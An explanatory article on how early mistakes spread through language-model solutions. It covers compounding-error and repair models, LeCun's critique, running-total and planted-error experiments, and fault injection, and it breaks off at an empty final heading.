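# Error propagation in stepwise and non-stepwise tasks: how early mistakes spread in language-model solutions, and when later checks correct them

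## How an early mistake can spread, and what makes a task stepwise

Error propagation is the spread of a mistake from one part of a solution to the parts that build on it. It happens in large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they write an answer in small pieces and use the earlier pieces to write each new one. It matters more as people give these models longer jobs, such as proofs and whole programs, in which many pieces have to fit together. Some early mistakes ruin everything that follows, while others do no harm, or the model corrects them a few lines later. Much of the research is about when each of these happens and how far an outside check can change the outcome.

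### Writing from a prefix

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Engineers call this way of generating text autoregressive. The part of the solution written so far is the prefix. According to the online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, any concept or strategy the model may have exists only inside the computation for a single token, and the next computation has to start again from the text alone.

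Suppose a model writes that 12 times 15 is 168, when it is 180. Nothing in the prefix marks the 168 as suspect, and the model processes it just as it does the numbers in the question. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), researchers inserted an intermediate result from a different problem into a model's half-finished reasoning. When the model wrote out its intermediate results often, it tended to continue with correct steps from the inserted result, disregarding its own earlier reasoning.

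Ordinary training does little to stop early mistakes from spreading. During training, a model predicts the next token of text that somebody else wrote, so the prefix never contains the model's own mistakes, whereas in use it does. This mismatch is called exposure bias, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2015 paper. Some models make mistakes more often once their context contains earlier ones, an effect known as self-conditioning.

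### A word problem and a program

Researchers use word problems like this one. A bakery fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each, throws away 24 burnt rolls, packs the rest in bags of 6 and sells every bag for £3. How much money does it take? The correct steps give 180 rolls, 156 rolls, 26 bags and £78. A model that miscalculates the first step as 168 then gets 144 rolls, 24 bags and £72. Its arithmetic is correct in the other three steps, but the answer is wrong. If it had written 170 instead, the third step would have given 24⅓ bags, which might have made a reader or the model look back, but 168 produces no fraction that would hint at the mistake.

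Suppose a user asks a model for a short program that records a small library's loans and returns and lists the books each borrower has out. The model starts with a table that stores one title for each borrower. This is valid code, and it works as long as everybody borrows one book at a time. Research on code completion uses the term "potential bug" for a line like this, which is harmless under some continuations and faulty under others. The model then writes the functions for lending, returning and listing, and all of them assume one title per person. When somebody borrows a second book before returning the first, the new title overwrites the old one.

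The most important difference is whether anyone can judge the unfinished solution. Anyone with a calculator can reject the bakery's first line as soon as it appears. The library's first line is neither right nor wrong yet, because that depends on code that hasn't been written.

Later parts depend on the early choice in both cases, but they take over different things. The bakery's later lines inherit a number. The library's later functions inherit an assumption, which nobody has written down anywhere, about what a loan looks like. That in turn decides how much work it takes to undo the mistake. To repair the word problem, one replaces the 168 and recomputes three lines by the same rules as before. To repair the program, one has to change the table and then rewrite every function that touches it, with fresh decisions to make in each. (Which book does "return" refer to, now that there may be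 two?)

A task is stepwise if a reader can judge a partial solution as it stands, because each step follows from earlier ones by a checkable rule. It is non-stepwise if nobody can judge a solution reliably until much or all of it is there. These are the ends of a scale, not established technical categories. The nearest established idea is "sequential" structure, in which subtasks have a strict order and later ones depend on the results of earlier ones. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to use extra computation on an answer, defines this structure and adds that errors may propagate along it. But both the bakery and the library have that kind of dependence, so it can't distinguish them.

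Most real tasks fall between stepwise and non-stepwise, and the way people set them up can move them in either direction. A program becomes more stepwise if the model writes it function by function, with a test for each function. A test that lends two books to one person and then lists them reveals the faulty table after two functions instead of at the end. Parsel, a system that Yang and colleagues describe, similarly organises a solution as a tree of function-like elements. Word problems can become less stepwise. If a model takes £3 to be the price of a roll when it is the price of a bag, every line it writes will still pass an arithmetic check.

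A language model can also have trouble judging a step in isolation. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports that models used as judges struggle to disregard earlier errors in a chain, so simply asking one to mark every step works badly. The paper's method judges each claim only against earlier claims that have already passed as sound.

A step is whatever unit the experimenter treats as one move, such as a line of calculation or one call to a tool. The choice of unit affects how errors spread. In the experiments in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, models that wrote out their state after every few operations passed an error in one state on to the later ones. When they wrote it out less often, they recovered more, but they also got the written states wrong more often.

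### The compounding model

In the simplest mathematical account of error propagation, the model has a fixed probability *p* of getting each step right, and any wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. The chance of getting all *t* steps right is therefore *p* to the power *t*.

One can turn the formula round and ask how long a task the model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon length as the first step at which the share of runs without a mistake drops below a chosen level *s*, usually one half. Setting *p*^H = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives

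H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and its horizon is 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is 693 steps. The formula is usually read as bad news for long tasks, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it also means small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon. The move from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, even though it looks negligible on a test made of single questions. The horizon also depends heavily on *s*, the required success rate. If nine runs out of ten must be free of mistakes, the 99% model's horizon drops from 69 steps to about 10.

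Each of these numbers needs a unit, such as per line or per token. If a line of working has 20 tokens, 99% accuracy per line corresponds to about 99.95% per token. Using a per-line error rate in a per-token formula, or the reverse, makes the error rate wrong by a factor of about 20.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of the formula is an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models of the present kind can never be reliable. The formula appears in a set of notes on his July 2023 keynote at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI*, and the slides of a Harvard lecture with the same title, LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, set out the reasoning. All possible sequences of tokens form a branching tree, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. If any one token has probability *e* of taking the text out of the smaller tree, an answer of *n* tokens is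 correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the answer grows. With *e* at 1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he favours systems that plan with a learned model of the world. He repeated the verdict in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

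The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are independent of one another and that nothing ever repairs them. As Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman replied by asking whether the process might correct itself.

Independence between errors matters less than it seems to. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat *p*^*t* as "only a baseline" and give a more general formula. If λ is the chance that a run fails for good at step *t*, given that it has survived until then, the chance of surviving all the steps is the product of the (1 − λ) terms, however the errors depend on each other. The exponential collapse comes from λ staying the same at every step. If λ falls as the text grows, long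 answers can do much better.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens carry real risk, because the rest follow from grammar and the preceding text, and that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are risky, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are safe, the chance of a correct answer is about 61%. The argument relies on other people's findings, however, and the researchers concede that nobody has yet measured these quantities together on one benchmark. In contrast, *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of a reasoning error and shows that the bound rises with the length of the reasoning. This means longer reasoning is riskier, but a rising lower bound doesn't by itself imply that accuracy falls exponentially.

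The argument depends more on the assumption of no repair, which is also where LeCun's picture of the tree becomes ambiguous. Suppose a model writes that 12 times 15 is 168, corrects this to 180 two lines later, and finishes with the correct answer of £78. If the 168 left the tree of correct answers, the text later returned to it, so leaving the tree does not rule out a correct answer. If the 168 did not leave the tree, then *e* is much smaller than the rate at which models make slips. Either way, it is a mistake to use the rate of slips as *e* in (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

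### Adding repair

It takes only one more number to allow for repair. Let a solution be either on track or off track. At every step an on-track solution goes off track with probability *e*, and an off-track solution comes back with probability *r*. If *a* is the chance of being on track now, the chance at the next step is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *r*(1 − *a*).

The value of *a* stops changing when the flow out, *e* × *a*, equals the flow back in, *r* × (1 − *a*). Solving for *a* gives *r* / (*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.10, *a* is 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%.

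A model with a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and a 10% chance per step of fixing what is wrong will be on track 91% of the time after 100 steps, compared with 37% under the compounding model. After 1,000 steps, the figure is still 91%. Only 37% of the 100-step runs are free of mistakes, as in the compounding model. The difference comes from runs that show recovery, meaning they reach a correct final result despite a mistake in the prefix.

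The benefit of repair depends on its rate, *r*. If *r* is only 0.01, the long-run chance of being on track is 50%. Repair also makes almost no difference when a solution must have a high chance of being on track. In the example with *r* = 0.10, that chance drops below 95% at step 7, compared with step 6 without repair. Because some errors can't be repaired, Wang and colleagues add a third state, irreversible failure, for solutions that stay off track too long. In their illustration, a clean run goes wrong with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 per step. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

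The repair rate, *r*, depends on several abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and a model that is poor at any one of these will have a low *r*. The same paper found that, without outside help, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper's tentative explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. These are not current models, but the result suggests that *r* does not always improve when *e* does.

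### Which model fits

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a May post from Stanford, Miranda (2026) compares LeCun's formula with the two-state chain. He proposes plotting success against length for a real system with a checker attached to see which curve fits better. If the chain with repair fits better, he argues, the interesting comparison is between language models with and without a checker, and abandoning the whole family of models would be the wrong lesson. The post reports no fitted result.

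Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need fitted the results of METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. This is the compounding model with minutes in place of steps. In February 2026, however, Ord accepted a new analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in which the failure rate fell over the course of the task for every model tested. With a typical decline, a system that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant rate, and on 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84%.

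This counts against the plain exponential curve. It is weaker evidence that systems correct their mistakes, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline even if no system ever corrected one. The hard tasks would fail early, leaving mostly easy ones still running.

More direct evidence comes from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained a model to score partial solutions in mathematics, using the two-state structure with a "break" and a "repair" probability for each step. When they retrained it with the repair probability fixed at zero, results got worse in all four settings, by 0.8 points when the scorer picked the best of many finished answers and by 3.3 points when it guided a search through unfinished ones. A scorer evidently does worse if it cannot represent recovery from an error. The losses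 are modest, and this study did not fit a curve of success against length either.

Anyone who runs Miranda's test will need to be careful about marking. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of tool calls in which each call needed the result of the one before, and compared every call with a fixed answer key. After a wrong call, none of the 580 later steps counted as chances to return to the key did so. But the tools used hidden constants, so a model that had made a wrong call could not have worked out the keyed values however well it reasoned. As Noorain and colleagues observe, a model that corrects itself a fifth of the time would produce the same data under this marking as one that never does.

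### What a check involves

All the numbers so far change if a verifier checks the solution. A verifier is anything outside the running text that examines the solution, such as a compiler, a test suite, a program that checks formal proofs, or another language model. A model can also check its own work, but it often does so poorly. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors are presented as someone else's.

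The timing of the check matters as much as the choice of verifier. An outcome check evaluates only the finished solution, as when a test suite runs on a complete program. A process reward model is a verifier trained to score a partial solution step by step. The model can also write several steps before each check, and the number of steps between checks is called the verification granularity. Delayed checking means checking less often than after every step, including only at the end.

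When a check fails, the least drastic response is to leave the mistake in place and continue with a comment. In *Self-Correction Bench*, appending the word "Wait" to a faulty answer was enough for models to start correcting it. A rollback deletes recent text and resumes from an earlier point, so the model no longer has the mistake in its prefix. A restart deletes everything the model has written and begins the solution again.

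For a stepwise task with a perfect verifier, the amount of work can depend heavily on when steps are checked and how far the language model goes back after a failure. Under the compounding model, if a solution has 500 steps and each has a 99% chance of being correct, checking every step and redoing only those that fail takes about 505 steps on average. Checking only the final outcome and restarting after each failure takes about 152 attempts on average, or 76,000 steps. This comparison mostly doesn't apply to the library program, because no verifier can reliably judge its first line.

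Real verifiers also let errors through. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a loop that checks each result before reusing it, tries again after a rejection and gives up after *R* failed tries. If a single try fails the check with probability ρ, and an accepted result is wrong with probability α, each step succeeds with probability at least (1 − ρ^*R*)(1 − α). Allowing more tries makes it less likely that all of them are rejected, but doesn't reduce α. With α at 1%, the guaranteed horizon can't exceed 69 steps, however many tries the loop allows. The guarantee is for the worst case, in which nothing later can repair an accepted error.

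Rolling back a model's text does not undo actions the model has already taken through tools. For example, deleting the text that sent an email does not unsend the email. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish rollback from compensation, which is a further action meant to offset the first. This further action can also fail.

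## Keeping a running total over a hundred turns

Adding up a list of numbers is about as stepwise as a task can be, and it is a good test of the assumption behind *p*^*t*, that a model is as accurate at the hundredth step as at the first. Sinha and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that accuracy fell as the sum went on, partly because of the mistakes already in the conversation.

### Execution without planning

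The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user names one or more of the words, and the model has to look up their values, add them to the total so far and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" stands for 88, "coach" for −31 and "doubt" for −64, and the user names them in that order, one per turn, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

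Sinha and colleagues made the task this simple because researchers disagree about why models fail on long problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) argued that even models built for reasoning eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer, and some researchers read such failures as an inability to reason. But a model can also fail because it lacks a fact, or because it knows what to do and slips while carrying it out, which Sinha and colleagues call execution. In their task, the dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the user's words supply the plan, so any mistake must come from execution.

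Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far, while turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is right, even if it started from a wrong total. Suppose the model replies 67 to "coach" instead of 57, and then 3 to "doubt". The 3 is the wrong total, but the turn counts as correct because 67 − 64 is 3. Turn accuracy therefore counts only new mistakes, not those carried over from earlier steps, like the wrong number of rolls in the bakery problem.

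With one word per turn and no written working, all the models except the two smallest (4 billion parameters each) got the first turn right almost every time. But task accuracy fell quickly, and even Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same drop. Larger models stayed above 50% for many more turns than smaller ones from the same family, although they were about equally accurate on the first turn.

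The researchers then tested parts of the task separately. Models looked up words almost perfectly over long runs when that was their only task, and they added pairs of numbers almost perfectly too. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly, but it declined faster when the model also had to look up each word. The hard part, then, is keeping a total up to date while doing something else.

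### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, although the constant-error formula assumes it is constant. One possible cause is the growing length of the conversation, since models often do worse with long contexts. Another is the growing number of wrong answers in it. In an ordinary run these happen together, so nobody can tell from the results which one lowers accuracy.

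Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of context length from the effect of past errors by replacing the model's earlier replies with their own, in the same format. They chose what share of these replies would be wrong and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct and the model still does worse than at turn 1, the cause is the length of the context. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, length can't explain the further drop, because it hasn't changed.

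Even with a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of wrong replies in the history increased, an effect called self-conditioning.

Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with mistakes in them. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but still lost accuracy if it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect, called self-conditioning, comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including patterns of mistakes.

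A similar effect appears outside this artificial task. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong answer in a chat, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked for a solution without pointing out the error. Performance dropped by 38% on mathematics problems and 40% on coding problems in tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In small open models, it dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The mechanism may be different, because the question stays the same in these chats and a model can fail by copying the wrong answer, whereas every turn of the running total needs a new number.

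A single wrong number doesn't always lead to more mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process and had it begin each reply with a count of the records so far. Without interference, the model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count by 10 at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly 10 too high. According to Serval, the count was more reliable than the running total because adding one is much easier than looking up a word and adding a two-digit number.

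### Thinking, forgetting and checking

Self-conditioning disappeared when the models could think before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write a long private chain of thought before each answer, and the Qwen3 models can run with this thinking on or off. With it on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were.

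Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever it finds in the text. The second is that the software removes the private reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The researchers read some of the reasoning and saw that it did not refer back to earlier totals, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. (A model can do without the old totals because all the words the user has named are still in the conversation.) But the experiment changed the training and the handling of old reasoning together, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

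Nam and colleagues found evidence that casts some doubt on the simplest version of the training explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did not protect small models from wrong answers earlier in a chat. Models trained on chats with planted mistakes performed 43% to 60% better in such situations than models given the ordinary training. If reinforcement learning protects the Qwen3 models, it may have to include some practice with mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and it had up to 2,048 tokens for thinking in these tests, so a little thinking may not be enough for every task.

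Sinha and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step and gave them histories with reasoning for every past turn, some of it wrong. The Gemma3 models still conditioned on the mistakes, so written reasoning alone didn't help. This test is harder to interpret than the others because the experimenters must choose how to insert an error. If they change only the final number, it contradicts the reasoning above it, and if they write faulty reasoning, they must decide whether the fault is in the lookup or in the addition. When they removed the reasoning from the history instead, the models stopped writing any of their own.

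A cruder remedy is to delete the old history. The researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3 12B, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model could continue the task. This works because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. It would work poorly for the library program, whose later functions depend on a table from the beginning. A short window removes old mistakes and also shortens the context, so we can't tell from the improvement how much each change helped.

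*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) extends the same idea to tasks that depend on earlier context. Its hypothesis is that a model behaves better with a short context than with a long one, so the model compresses its context and continues from the shorter version. A summary can preserve an early fact that a sliding window would lose, but it can also preserve a wrong total.

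Outside help can correct an inherited mistake. In Serval's ledger, a short reminder of the true count before every message brought all 20 runs back to the right number within two steps. However, this requires someone to know the true count, and adding other text to the context can cause errors. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in all 20 runs, and so did a list of the codes the model had already seen, meant to help with another part of the task.

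To catch earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first. But the checks used so many tokens that these models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved at all, because they often failed at the check itself and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

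Thinking also lets a model do far more in one turn. One test measured the largest number of words each model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-error formula, these limits correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude.

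These counts describe the models of 2025, several generations ago. A network could also, in principle, learn to add a list of numbers all at once instead of one after another, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of small matrix multiplications, which probably can't be shortened in the same way. Models without thinking failed to multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped a great deal, as it had with addition.

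### The arithmetic of a rising error rate

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, the October 2026 paper whose checking loop appeared earlier, includes a simple formula for errors that breed more errors. Let *q* be the chance of a mistake at a step when everything before it is correct, and let each earlier mistake add a fixed amount *c* to that chance. Since nobody knows in advance which steps will go wrong, the formula adds up their probabilities:

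*q*<sub>*t*</sub> = *q* + *c* × (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *q*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

Moving on by one step adds one more term, *c* × *q*<sub>*t*</sub>, to the right-hand side. Each error rate is therefore (1 + *c*) times the one before it, which gives

*q*<sub>*t*</sub> = *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1).

If *q* is 1% and *c* is 0.02, every earlier mistake adds two percentage points to the error rate. The error rate is 1% at the first step, 1.02% at the second, about 2.6% at step 50 and about 7% at step 100. The expected number of mistakes over 100 steps is about 3.1, compared with one at a constant 1% error rate.

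The paper does not fit *q* or *c* to any data, so the 0.02 is only an illustration. It presents the formula as a rough approximation in which mistakes never fade from the context and their effects add up. The formula can't hold for very long runs, because with the numbers above, the probability of a mistake passes 100% at step 234.

Self-conditioning adds mistakes only to runs that have already gone wrong, so it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run. Until the first mistake, there are no earlier mistakes to condition on, so the error rate stays at 1% per step and the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%.

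Self-conditioning therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Task accuracy drops at the first mistake, and nothing after that changes it. The same is true of horizon length, which Sinha and colleagues define from task accuracy. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where a few mistakes are tolerable or a later correction counts, because the number of mistakes after the first then affects the result.

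An error rate can also rise for other reasons. In Serval's ledger, the model had to recognise codes it had seen before, and its error rate on this part rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest. Earlier errors of the same kind can't have caused the rise, because this rate counts only the first such error in each run. Some of the later codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps back, which was impossible early on, and the model also began to "recognise" new codes. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed no more in the second half than in the first.

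### Longer procedures

In other tests, models have to follow long procedures in a single reply. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, wrote 55,000 arithmetic problems and tested 15 models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each problem gives two starting numbers and a list of instructions such as "add the third result to the second", and the model must return the last result. On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% with 95 steps. Accuracy fell by another 24 points when a step could use any of the last seven results instead of only the most recent ones.

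Panda and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor tracking of intermediate results, not just bad arithmetic. The model often carried out too few steps or answered too early. If its first answer was wrong, it almost never gave a correct one later in the same reply. However, the share of replies containing any readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, so missing answers could account for up to 25 of the 43 points lost, and those failures need not involve an early mistake that spread. Models also did 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where results could run to almost 200 digits.

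The decline is also much slower than the compounding model predicts. If the 63% success rate at 5 steps reflected a constant error rate, success at 95 steps would be about 0.02%, but the observed rate was 20%. As with Ord's data on agents, a mixture could explain this without any self-correction. In this case, the mixture would be of strong and weak models and of easy and hard procedures. The study left out commercial frontier models.

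*LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each of which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When it came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. Frontier models can handle each individual step, and *LongCoT* concludes that they fail because of a limited ability to reason over long stretches.

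That conclusion leaves the cause rather open. A model whose only weakness is a constant 0.5% error rate per step would solve a problem that needs 500 steps about 8% of the time. The steps in *LongCoT* also form a network that the model has to find its way through, so planning, which the running-total task was designed to remove, is part of the difficulty.

Reasoning models also struggle with long deductions. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, tested eight of them on logic problems written in the programming language Prolog, and none did better than chance once the deductions were deep enough. The hardest problems needed 22 levels of deduction and filled 62,000 tokens. So even if thinking stops self-conditioning in the running total, reasoning models can still fail at long tasks for other reasons.

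### When any mistake counts as failure

The running total is an unusually strict task because it has only one correct plan, and a run counts as a failure from its first mistake onwards, even if the model later returns to the right total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task accuracy gives no credit for self-correction, which they consider promising for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. They also chose a wide range of values so that two wrong additions would seldom cancel out.

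The scoring is also strict about format. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote something like "39 + 51 = 90" instead of only the total, and the researchers marked this as an error because the rules forbade any working, though it would have satisfied a user who wanted to know the total. Formatting errors were rare in most of the other models and don't explain the overall decline.

Mistakes are harder to define in real tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed records of failed runs by AI agents and estimate that the agent kept repeating an earlier error in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These estimates are judgements based on descriptions of what went wrong. Nobody edited the early errors out of the agents' histories to see whether they would have done better, so some agents may have been stuck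 on a problem they could not solve.

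## Mistakes planted at different points of a worked solution

Researchers can plant a mistake in a correct solution, instead of editing mistakes out of a failed run, and let the model continue from there. They can then vary the mistake's position to test whether it does more harm near the beginning or the end.

An early mistake could do more harm than a late one, or less. In the bakery problem, a wrong number of rolls in the first line makes the next three lines wrong, while a wrong sum of money in the last line affects no other line. But the model has three more lines in which to correct the early mistake and none in which to correct the late one. Experiments have found both patterns, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in which mistakes the experimenters planted and where they stopped checking for effects.

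### Changing one step of a word problem

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* that late mistakes are worse than early ones. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open non-reasoning model, on GSM8K, a standard collection of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps. They changed one step in each correct solution and had the model continue from there. In some solutions they shifted a number by a small fixed amount, as if the model had miscalculated. In others they swapped an operator for its inverse, such as plus for minus or times for divided by.

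| Steps in the solution | Changed step | What changed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | number | 95.75 | 81.11 | 14.64 |
| 4 | 3 | number | 95.75 | 66.19 | 29.56 |
| 4 | 4 | number | 95.75 | 44.06 | 51.69 |
| 2 | 2 | operator | 98.85 | 54.88 | 43.97 |
| 3 | 2 | operator | 96.19 | 78.28 | 17.91 |
| 3 | 3 | operator | 96.19 | 39.41 | 56.78 |

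Zhang and colleagues call this late-stage fragility. They attribute it to a model becoming more committed to its line of reasoning as it writes, and so less able to revise it. Their correction method, ASCoT, treats late steps as riskier than early ones. When they weighted all steps equally, its accuracy on GSM8K with another small model fell from 86.9% to 84.3%. The unmodified model scored 86.2%, so the complete method improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

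The results could also have a simpler explanation than commitment, which is that every later step may repair the error with the same probability *r*, as in the two-state model. If an error causes a drop of *D* points when no steps are left, the drop should then be *D*(1 − *r*)^*m* points when *m* steps are left. In the four-step solutions, each further step after the mistake roughly halves the drop. With *D* = 51.7 and *r* = 0.47, the formula gives 27.4 points for one step left and 14.5 for two, close to the measured 29.6 and 14.6. Three data points can't confirm a formula with two adjustable numbers, but the fit shows that the pattern doesn't require the model to become more committed to an error as the solution proceeds. The operator errors are also consistent with this explanation. A wrong operator in step 2 causes a drop of 44 points if the solution ends there and 18 if one more step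 follows.

One comparison does support commitment as an explanation. A wrong operator in the last step lowered accuracy by 44 points in two-step solutions and 57 in three-step ones, although the model had no steps left in either. But the larger drop may be because longer problems are harder.

An appendix to the paper gives a second set of figures that doesn't match the first, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. In the appendix, the drops for wrong numbers are 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that position hardly matters. For operators, the appendix compares the last step of a two-step solution with the last step of a four-step one, so it doesn't compare early mistakes with late ones.

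It is also odd that a model reaches the right answer 44% of the time when the last step is wrong. The model may redo the calculation when it states its answer, or the planted mistake may have changed a number other than the result. In "156 ÷ 7 = 26", for example, the 7 is wrong, but the model can still copy the correct 26.

### Corrupting the computation itself

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the opposite pattern with a very different kind of mistake, a hardware fault that flips a single bit in a chip. High-energy particles and ageing silicon can cause such faults, and the program carries on without any warning. To imitate them, they flipped one bit per run while a model was generating text. A computation fault changes an intermediate value while the model is computing one token, and a memory fault changes one of the model's stored weights, which then stays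 wrong for the rest of the run. The model always picked its most probable token, so any difference from a fault-free run had to come from the flipped bit.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the position of a fault matters by placing one at token 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and HumanEval, which is a set of short programming problems marked by running tests on the finished program. On both tasks, the model was less likely to recover from an early fault than from a later one, and memory faults were slightly worse than computation faults. The researchers suggest that the first tokens often set the direction of an answer, which later tokens fill in.

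A computation fault in the first token lowered accuracy more on programming tasks than on word problems. Averaged over three small models, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.5% on HumanEval and from 61.2% to 60.0% on GSM8K. When the fault was at a randomly chosen later token, accuracy fell only to 42.0% and 60.5%, respectively. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the start of a program determines more of what follows than the start of a calculation does.

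These results conflict less with the late-stage result than they seem to. Solutions to GSM8K problems can run to 200 or 300 tokens (Qwen2.5-7B averaged 298 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues), so a fault at token 64 may still fall in the first part of the solution. Zhang and colleagues report no results for mistakes in the first step, so the two studies may hardly overlap in the positions they test. An early memory fault can also do more damage than a late one because the damaged weight is used to calculate every later token.

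A flipped bit is also an unusual kind of mistake. Most flips fade inside the network without changing anything important, which helps explain why the losses are so small. Some have effects that a miscalculation would not have. For example, one of the models sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

Position may matter less than which token the fault hits. Huang and colleagues took a single word problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from 4 to 64. At most positions the model still got the answer right nearly every time, but at two of them accuracy dropped by up to 10%. They think the tokens at those two positions probably carry a number or a turn in the argument, rather than a word like "the". This agrees with Arbuzov and colleagues' claim that only a small share of tokens carries real risk.

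### A wrong answer at the start of a long trace

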